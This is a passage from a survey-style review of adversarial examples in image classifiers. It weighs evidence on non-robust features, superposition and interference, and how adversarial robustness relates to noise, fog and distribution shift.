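A reverse test supports their view more strongly. They extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, starting from random noise. A new contrastive network trained on these features reached 60.0% accuracy, but a supervised one reached only 18.7%. Starting from photographs, the figures were 41.8% and 22.2%. Supervised training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so the faintness of the features is a less convincing explanation for the supervised network's low accuracy. The two kinds of training seem to use partly different non-robust features.

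The feature account has limits as an explanation of transfer. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks of the same architecture. Part of the gap came from the attack's objective. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a contrastive classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while one that pushed the image's activations away from their original values lowered it to 33.2%.

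Usefulness across training methods is therefore a reasonable test of how widely networks share a pattern, but a poor test of whether it exists. To support the existence claim, a pattern only has to predict labels on new images, and one that only a single method can find may do that.

Li and colleagues also question whether robust data produce robust networks. They trained supervised networks on robustified CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with AutoAttack. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 18.9%, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had found with PGD. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it was about 12% for the supervised networks and 0.2% for contrastive networks trained on robustified images. Robustness also depended on the training procedure. In one comparison, adding random flips, crops and colour changes raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from 8.2% to 20.8%.

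Li and colleagues conclude that part of the vulnerability lies in the model. Crawford and colleagues tested whether bugs were responsible and found that they mostly were not. Fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks on their network trained on robustified images scored as bugs, although its robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They then used the network trained on robustified images as the filter for a second round of robustified images. The results looked like the random pictures the procedure had started from, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. The network had apparently learned non-robust features from images designed to exclude them.

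Crawford and colleagues explain that robust features may be built from many non-robust ones, so a network can learn the non-robust features without learning the robust feature they form. On this view, the features a network uses depend on how it processes the image as well as on the dataset.

### Medical images

Mouton and colleagues used five medical datasets, including CT scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides, to test whether non-robust features exist and whether networks rely on them. They built relabelled images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and trained new networks on them. Class-averaged accuracy on normal test images was 59.2% for tissue slides (11% by chance) and 81.6% for pneumonia in X-rays (50% by chance). They chose the targets at random, so robust features may have leaked into these results, as they did in Goh's test. Using fixed targets would give firmer evidence.

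They also trained networks adversarially, to discourage the use of non-robust features, and tested them on normal and corrupted images. The corruptions included blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The table shows the results for tissue slides and retinal scans, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary, normal images | Adversarial, normal images | Ordinary, corrupted | Adversarial, corrupted |
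|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans | 82.9 | 72.6 | 27.7 | 60.9 |

Across the datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points, except in the pneumonia task, where it didn't help. Networks trained only on the relabelled images also generally lost most of their accuracy under corruption, which fits the idea that non-robust features cause the drop. In the pneumonia task, however, the network trained on relabelled images did well even on corrupted X-rays.

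These results support the reliance claim, because networks do worse on normal images when training discourages fragile patterns. But adversarial training changes more than the choice of features, so features may not explain the whole difference. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, and all the networks had the same architecture. None of the networks trained on corrupted images, and Mouton and colleagues say that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

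### Errors on unaltered photographs

If networks rely on fragile patterns, those patterns should sometimes mislead them even without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues looked for examples among the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.15% accuracy) with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1 (70.4%). Both networks were right on 33,071 images and both were wrong on 9,787. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002, and only the robust one was right on 2,140, or 4.28% of the total. Zhang and colleagues call these 2,140 images jammed, and argue that misleading non-robust cues overpower the evidence a person would use.

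Any two different networks will each get some images right that the other gets wrong. Two ordinary networks of equal accuracy would produce a jammed set of the same size if exactly one of them was right on 8.6% of images. Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison between two ordinary networks, so we can't attribute the 4.28% to robustness.

Their own figures give some reason for doubt. As the budget used in adversarial training falls from 3 to 1 to 0.5, the number of jammed images rises from 1,807 to 2,140 to 2,317. At a budget of zero, the second network would be another ordinary network, and the trend suggests it would produce at least as many jammed images. But the robust network's accuracy also rises as the budget falls, so the trend alone doesn't settle the matter.

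Zhang and colleagues then removed fine detail from the jammed images with a low-pass filter, which keeps only gradual changes in brightness and colour across an image. At the best setting, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the filtered images correctly, which they take as evidence that the fine detail had caused errors.

Selection could produce much of the same effect. The ordinary network got every jammed image wrong by definition, so its accuracy on them could only rise. Suppose the network classifies about half of a group of borderline images correctly, and any slight alteration changes which ones it gets right. If we pick out the images it got wrong and alter them slightly, it will get about half of them right, even if the alteration has nothing to do with misleading detail.

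The same filter lowered accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on the images that both networks had classified correctly, but accuracy on those images could only fall. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the images that both networks got wrong are classified correctly after filtering. Those images are probably harder, so they would still be an imperfect control. Images that one ordinary network gets wrong and another gets right would be a better one.

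Other experiments in the paper also fit the borderline explanation. Cropping 2% from the edges and enlarging the picture removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the jammed set and added 873 new ones. Zhang and colleagues call this the substitution paradox, because individual jammed images are fragile while their total number hardly changes. We should expect this if many of them are close calls. Some jammed images also recovered when the team painted over a 2% border, which leaves the fine detail in the rest of the picture untouched. Which images are jammed also depends heavily on the networks. The jammed sets for different architectures typically shared less than 15% of the images in either set.

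In the last test, Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse content of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the combination the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of pairs. When they split a jammed image and recombined its own parts, the network still gave the wrong label 99.9% of the time, so the editing did not cause the low rate. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the right coarse structure.

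That may be so, but a borderline image would give the same result, because it contains no separate misleading pattern to transplant. A useful comparison would be how often transplanting fine detail from a correctly classified image makes the classifier give another picture that image's label. If that is equally rare, the test is weak evidence about misleading cues in particular.

### Feature or artefact?

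Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a pattern can be an artefact as well as useful signal or random noise. An artefact is introduced by the method of observation, but it can still be predictive. For example, we can use lens flare in a photograph to infer where the light source is and how bright it is, even though the coloured discs come from the lens, not the scene.

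Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing. A finite sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. A non-robust feature could similarly be a by-product of a network's image processing that happens to track the label. The relabelled-data experiment can't rule this out, because it tests only whether a pattern predicts the label.

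A pattern also isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Those contrasts are real and can explain why one bird's display attracts a mate. Buckner thinks that some patterns that only networks can detect may likewise be useful in science, for example in predicting how proteins fold.

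One of Buckner's proposed tests is triangulation, which means looking for the same pattern with several methods and trusting it more if they agree. Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods is similar, and its results count somewhat against non-robust features. But disagreement between methods is weaker evidence than agreement, because a method can miss a real pattern, as human eyes would with the bird's plumage. Buckner also warns that researchers can't tell what to vary until they know which design choices produce which patterns.

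Buckner's other test is intervention. A flickering forest path used to give Buckner migraines with a visible aura, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the aura would not have changed the trees. For a pattern that predicts "cat", a comparable experiment would change the animal's fur, the camera and the image compression one at a time to see which change alters the pattern. Whether the pattern is an artefact might still depend on the purpose, as Buckner says it does for artefacts in general. A pattern from the camera would be an artefact to someone studying cats, but a real feature to someone identifying the camera.

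## Interference between features inside the network

Buckner suggests that a non-robust feature can be a by-product of how a network processes images. If so, part of the explanation for adversarial examples should lie inside the network. One candidate is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. A feature in this sense is a direction in a layer's activations that represents some property.

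Stevinson and colleagues point out that superposition is hard to avoid. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has to tell 1,000 ImageNet classes apart using 512 activations, which allow at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. The network can represent more features than that because most features are absent from any one image, so overlapping features seldom interfere with each other. But an attacker can produce combinations of features that ordinary images almost never contain.

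### How one feature alters the readout of another

Suppose a layer's activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each direction v has length 1 and each a is the strength of one feature. A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from the other features, and it is zero if their directions are orthogonal to vⱼ.

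Three features in two dimensions can point 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so if a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the strengths of the features in an image, the readout of the first feature is a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃. Suppose the network treats this feature as present when its readout is above 0.5. An image with a₁ = 0.7 and the other two at zero has a readout of 0.7. Raising the second and third features to 0.25 each lowers the readout to 0.45, so the network misses the first feature although a₁ hasn't changed.

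A classifier that picked the largest of these three readouts would not make this kind of mistake. Each readout equals 1.5 times the feature's own activation minus half the sum of all three, so the strongest feature always has the highest readout. The overlaps have to be uneven to corrupt a comparison between classes.

Stevinson and colleagues give an example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The third overlaps positively with the first and negatively with the second. Let each feature be the evidence for one class, and let the correct label be the class with the most evidence. The table shows a small attack on this arrangement.

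| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Readout before | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.11 |
| Evidence after | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Readout after | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

Class 2 still has the most evidence after the attack, but class 1 now has the highest readout. The small amount of evidence for class 3 raised class 1's readout by 0.05 and lowered class 2's by the same amount. If the three directions were orthogonal, each readout would equal the evidence for its class, and the prediction would change only when the correct label did.

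What an attacker can do depends on the directions of the features as well as the number of features and dimensions. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), evidence for class 3 would raise the readouts of classes 1 and 2 equally, so it could not change which of them is higher.

### Superposition in a small network

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected this interference to adversarial examples, using a network that compresses a list of features x into fewer hidden units and then tries to recover it:

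h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity. When features are common, the network does best by storing a few of them without overlap and dropping the rest. When they are rare, two overlapping features seldom occur together, so storing more of them adds little error. Researchers can therefore control the amount of superposition by changing S.

Without superposition, the output for the first feature depends only on the first input, with a weight of 1. With superposition, it also depends slightly on many others. Suppose 99 other inputs have weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Ignoring the ReLU, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can move the output 1.41 times as far as without the extra weights. An attacker who can move every input by the same amount, as in an ℓ∞ ball, can move it 10.9 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues described how many small contributions add up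 in this way, and here the small weights come from interference.

In the experiments, vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks of up to a tenth of the average input norm more than tripled as superposition formed. Vulnerability closely followed features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights in W divided by the number of hidden units. More training data would not help, because the best solution for unlimited sparse data still uses superposition.

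This correlation may be confounded. Raising the sparsity also makes the network represent more features, which gives an attacker more to alter, and that alone might make the network more vulnerable. The measure also fails in ordinary networks because multiplying the weights by a constant changes it arbitrarily, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) note in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. This scaling problem matters less in the toy model because the same W encodes and decodes the features and its scale affects the output.

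Conversely, adversarial training reduces superposition, at least in toy models. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced this earlier finding in a network with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Training on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs gave fewer features per dimension at all four sparsity levels tested, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. *Toy Models of Superposition* had reported a similar effect, but removing superposition entirely took attacks of 80% of the input norm, which would be unrealistically large for images.

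### Indirect measures in larger networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. If features interfere less, a given number of directions should rebuild the activations more accurately.

Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 fit this prediction. Among networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, autoencoders limited to 8, 16 or 32 active directions had lower error on the more robust ones. Attacks also seem to disturb many features at once. In the last group of layers, an ordinary image activates about 126 autoencoder features on average. PGD raises this to about 351, but the one-step attack raises it only to about 128.

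Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition, because it doesn't measure the angles between features. A network that represented fewer or simpler features would also have lower reconstruction error, even if those features overlapped just as much.

The same proxy changes in the same direction in a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small with and without attacks on the vectors that represent its input words. The version trained with attacks had 2.65% lower reconstruction error and used 26% fewer autoencoder features on a task that requires picking the right name to finish a sentence.

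Bereska and colleagues measured something different and found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They compute each autoencoder feature's share p of the total activation and define the number of effective features as

F = exp( −Σ p log p )

Three features with equal shares give a feature count, F, of 3, while shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter give about 2.8. Superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

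In small networks trained to separate two classes, adversarial training increased F up to twofold. With ten classes, it could lower F by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. This increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity and by dropping features when they don't.

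This is good evidence against the simple prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. It doesn't rule out interference as a reason attacks work, because F is a count of features and doesn't measure whether they overlap in ways that help an attacker. Autoencoder results also depend on settings such as the number of directions in the list, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only for comparisons.

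All of these experiments on larger networks change robustness, through adversarial training, and then look for a change in superposition. If the network drops fragile features during this training, superposition will fall whether or not it had made the network vulnerable. Testing the opposite causal direction would mean reducing superposition directly and then attacking the network.

### Predicting an attack from the geometry

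Stevinson and colleagues did this in a synthetic task where they could control the overlap. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A program can therefore recompute the correct label after an attack, and an attack counts only if it changes the prediction but not the correct label. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and scores class c by the dot product of h with a direction w_c.

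To turn class s into class t, the attacker wants to raise the score of t relative to that of s. A change δ raises this difference by δ · Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). For a given ℓ2 size, the increase is largest when the two vectors are parallel, so the best attack is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attack in the table above follows this rule. Its changes to the three classes are in the ratio 1 : −1 : 1.41, so the largest change is to the class that is neither source nor target.

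The attacks PGD found were close to the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for orthogonal ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10 and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random directions scored about 0. This match is weaker evidence for the role of superposition than it may seem, because the network is linear. The gradient of a score difference is therefore the same at every input, and PGD should find that direction whether or not the features overlap.

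Varying the overlap provides better evidence. When m equalled k, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues added classes without adding dimensions, robust accuracy fell steeply, as the percentages in the table show.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
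| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy is below 100% even with one class per dimension, possibly because it also counts ordinary mistakes. Adding classes makes the task harder as well as increasing overlap, so the fall in accuracy may not be due to overlap alone. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly objects that the test with m equal to k widened the layer instead of removing overlap at a fixed width. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction orthogonal to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

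### Why attacks might transfer

The best attack depends only on the dot products between feature directions. Rotating all the directions together leaves these dot products unchanged, so two networks whose features differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the data can lead separately trained networks to such arrangements, because networks do better when features that often occur together interfere less.

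The experiments used three versions of the task. When inputs occurred independently, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When inputs occurred in fixed pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle and neighbours tended to occur together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. For networks with six classes and two dimensions, the correlation between two networks' arrangements rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across the three versions.

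Image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 also arrange their classes similarly from one run to the next, such as placing cats close to dogs. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of other photographs, accuracy approached 100% and the arrangement of the classes became random. Attacks that rely on this arrangement should therefore transfer poorly between such networks. Testing this would be useful because all the transfer rates given above come from the synthetic task.

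### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process the patches together. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack they compared two lists of numbers, leaving out the source and target classes:

- the predicted effect on each class, w_c · (w_t − w_s), which depends only on the last layer's weights
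- the effect of the pixel change on each class's score, estimated from the gradient of that score

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between pairs of class directions. Accuracies are percentages. The attack is PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Width of the added layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between the two lists | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
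| Accuracy, unaltered images | 57.6 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |

The correlation rises as the layer narrows, which the theory predicts. The same trend appeared on three other datasets and in two other architectures. It also appeared without an added layer, when stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made the network use fewer dimensions.

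Part of this correlation follows from the design. The class scores are a linear function of the narrow layer's activations, so an attack that shifts those activations by Δh changes the score of class c by roughly w_c · Δh. With only two dimensions, a shift that raises the target's score relative to the source's must lie within 90 degrees of w_t − w_s, and it tends to affect the other eight classes in a similar pattern. The correlation of 0.89 shows that attacks disturb other classes through the overlap, but not that the overlap is necessary for attacks to succeed.

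Widening the last layer from 2 to 10 cut the overlap between class directions by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. It fell from 20% to 15% as a share of accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy on corrupted images rose much more, from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. The results under attack also imply that this overlap is not the main reason these networks are vulnerable. Superposition in earlier layers might still be, since widening the last layer doesn't remove it.

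Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and the researchers suggest that superposition may matter most in networks with little capacity.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi used the toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units to study why adversarial training reduces superposition. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training makes the network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they need to overlap less. This explanation combines the data account with the network account.

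To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and labelled them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labelled them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity. At the two highest levels, the ordinarily trained network dropped none, so it could store them all.

The match is perfect, but the experiment's design made it likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input norm, or roughly 1 with these feature strengths. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could erase or fake one with a fraction of the budget, and the model can drop it with little added reconstruction error. The toy model also has no class labels, so none of its features can be non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi calls the setup an approximation for this reason. The experiment shows that adversarial training can lower superposition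 by discarding weak features, but not that the features discarded in an image classifier are the predictive, fragile ones.

### Do the two accounts compete?

The data account concerns which patterns predict the label, and the superposition account concerns how a network stores those patterns, so both could be true of the same network. For example, a network could learn a fragile texture because the texture predicts "dog", and store it along a direction that overlaps with the one for "cat".

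According to Ilyas and colleagues, whether a feature is fragile depends on the data and on the changes an attacker is allowed to make. Stevinson and colleagues disagree, arguing that the same feature could be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it interferes with them.

In simple models, either cause alone can produce adversarial vulnerability. The earlier example with features A and B involved no superposition, but a small shift still defeated the most accurate classifier. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network with enough dimensions could resist every attack given the same kind of data, so the narrower networks' vulnerability came from how they stored features. How much each cause contributes in real classifiers remains an open question.

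Much of the evidence fits both the data account and the superposition account. Attacks could transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile features or because they arrange their features alike. Adversarial training could reduce superposition because the network drops fragile features or because overlap between features harms robustness. Even a strong correlation between superposition and vulnerability fits the data account if networks that store more features also use more fragile ones.

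The relabelled-data experiment is more informative. Suppose an attack works purely through interference, so that adding evidence for class 3 raises the readout of class 1. A second network trained on the attacked inputs, labelled "class 1", would learn that evidence for class 3 indicates class 1. It would then do badly on normal data, even if the original attack transfers easily between ordinary networks. An attack that transfers but produces this poor performance when used for training would therefore point to interference that the ordinary networks share.

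Standard attacks on CIFAR-10 don't fit that description, since Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on them that learned to classify normal images. Interference alone therefore can't explain those attacks. It might explain Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which fool one network and contain nothing for another to learn, if those examples exploit an arrangement peculiar to the attacked network. In the synthetic task, researchers could run the test cleanly by letting the attacker change only evidence that concerns neither the source class nor the target. Otherwise the attack also adds some real evidence for the target, which a new network could learn from.

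Another decisive experiment would reduce the overlap between features while keeping the data, the layer's width, the features and the ordinary accuracy the same. Robust accuracy should rise if the vulnerability comes mainly from how the network stores features, but hardly change if it comes mainly from the data, because a fragile pattern stays fragile however the network stores it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists it as an open question whether reducing overlap at fixed capacity can improve robustness without hurting performance. Comparing wide networks with narrow ones doesn't test this well, because a narrow layer may also hold fewer features and so need no more superposition than a wide one.

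## Do robustness to attack, noise and natural shift go together?

Networks that fail under attack also fail in fog, in noise and against unfamiliar backgrounds. One of the 2019 responses to Ilyas and colleagues argued that these failures are a single problem, and that non-robust features are a special case of a principle that researchers on distribution shift already accepted. The argument has five steps:

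1. Natural images contain many patterns that predict the label, including some that people hardly notice.
2. Training rewards a network for using any of these patterns, whether or not they would survive a change in the data.
3. When a change disrupts a pattern that the network relies on, the network makes mistakes.
4. An adversarial attack is the worst case of such a change.
5. Adversarial examples and failures under natural shift therefore have the same cause, and researchers should study them together.

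Evidence for step 1 comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019). They trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures from which they had removed everything but the finest detail. These high-pass filtered pictures look plain grey to people, but the networks classified more than 50% of them correctly, with a thousand classes to choose from. With the opposite filter, which left only blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%. Networks can therefore learn to use either kind of pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary network, which sees the whole picture, relies on either of them.

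Step 4 is true in the formal sense that adversarial risk in an epsilon-ball equals the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of distributions. But the usual ball doesn't contain a distribution of foggy images, so this equality doesn't connect attacks to fog.

Step 5 is the weakest, because two failures can both come from superficial patterns without coming from the same one. Suppose a network fails under attack because it relies on faint textures, and fails in fog because it relies on strong contrast. Fixing the first failure might do nothing for the second, or make it worse. The claims that the failures share a cause and that they share a remedy therefore need separate tests.

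Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, welcomed the filtering result as further evidence that networks use patterns people can't understand. They added that most researchers had seen fragility to noise as a fault that better models would not have, but that useful non-robust features might also cause it. They agreed that small pixel changes are only a small part of what a network should withstand.

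### From errors in noise to the nearest error

For Gaussian noise, the connection with attacks is more than an analogy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked how close the nearest error should be to an image, given how often the network misclassifies noisy copies of it. If the decision boundary is flat, the answer takes four steps:

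1. Let the boundary lie at ℓ2 distance d from the image. Every point beyond it is an error.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Along any single direction, including the one that leads straight to the boundary, the noise is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are.
3. A noisy copy is an error if the noise in that direction exceeds d. The probability of this is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t.
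4. Set this probability equal to the observed error rate μ and solve for d.

The result is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% on noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of about σ√n from the original, where n is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so this distance is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

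In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away. The gap between random and worst-case changes grows with the number of pixels, even with the simplest possible boundary.

By the same formula, a network with a flat boundary can withstand attacks within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 only if it misclassifies at most about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1.

### How closely real networks fit

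A neural network's decision boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. They plotted the medians for groups of 50 images. Most points lay close to the line the formula predicts, both for ordinary networks and for those trained on noisy images.

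The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line. Its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise would predict. On average, adversarial training raised both the distance to the nearest error and the tolerated noise level, but it had a larger effect on the distance, while training on noise had a larger effect on the noise level.

Individual images can fit the formula less well than the medians do. For a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. With a flat boundary that close, 38% of noisy copies would be misclassified, so either noise often produced that other label or the boundary was not flat there.

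Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the boundary. If a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, and μ is below a half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit. A classifier therefore cannot be robust to small changes around noisy images unless its error rate on those images is very low.

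The theorem doesn't cover the clean, noise-free image. Suppose a classifier is wrong only at points more than 5.71 away from a clean CIFAR-10 image. About 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 lie that far away, so the error rate matches the earlier example, but the error nearest the clean image is 5.71 away instead of 0.23. Only experiments can establish that real networks don't behave this way.

The inequality also guarantees nearby errors only when the error rate in noise is high. A low rate doesn't rule them out, because small regions of error can lie close to an image and take up almost none of the space that noise reaches. The "bugs" that Nakkiran constructed may lie in such regions, since slight random changes usually undid them.

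MNIST is an exception to the pattern. The adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues withstands ℓ∞ changes largely by thresholding pixel values. Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate than an ordinary network under both Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 (78.2% against 96.9%) and pepper noise (27.5% against 81.4%).

Several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, seemed to resist attacks only because they disrupted the gradients that the attacks follow. None of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, so testing on noisy images would have raised doubts about them without the need for an attack.

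### Noise improves, fog gets worse

If one remedy worked for all these failures, a network trained to resist attacks should also cope better with corruptions that no attacker designed. Yin and colleagues trained networks in four ways and tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. One of the four, AutoAugment, uses a varied mixture of image transformations that its designers had tuned for accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test included those. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity for each corruption.

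| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise or blur but reduced it on images with fog or reduced contrast. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on unaltered images, but this doesn't fully explain the loss in fog. It kept 83% of that accuracy in fog, while the ordinary network kept 93% of its own.

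Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy most at the highest severity, from 85.7% to 55.3% under reduced contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% in fog. The 2019 response to Ilyas and colleagues mistakenly gives the contrast figures as the result for fog.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change an image's low frequencies, while random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies.

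They tested the explanation by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training made networks much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. In another test, with noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two.

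This fits the idea that different robustness failures have the same kind of cause but no common remedy. Training against small pixel changes discourages a network from using fine detail, so it relies more on broad patterns, which fog disrupts.

Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the information in natural images is at low frequencies.

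Their results also show that removing fine, high-frequency detail from the input is not a reliable defence. Perturbations that fool an ordinary network contain more of this detail than natural images do, but the network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency. Against an adversarially trained network, PGD finds perturbations concentrated at lower frequencies.

AutoAugment was better than ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation. Training on varied changes seems to work better here than training on the worst small change, as it did in Robey's experiments with snow. Even so, protection can be surprisingly narrow. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images, and it classified 57% of pictures correctly under the heaviest Gaussian noise. When the same noisy pictures were saved as JPEG files, a change that people can hardly see, its accuracy fell to 10%.

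### Leaning on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make networks more vulnerable to shifts that leave the object clear but change its usual surroundings. Corruptions differ from these shifts because they degrade both the object and its surroundings.

They begin with linear regression on Gaussian data. The output depends only on some core features, but spurious features correlate with them. For a model with weights θ and ordinary risk R, an attacker with budget ε for each input raises the risk to

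R + 2cε‖θ‖\*√R + ε²‖θ‖\*²

where c = √(2/π), about 0.80, and ‖θ‖\* is the most that the prediction can change when the input moves by one unit in the attacker's norm. Adversarial training therefore favours models with a small ‖θ‖\*, even if they fit the data slightly less well.

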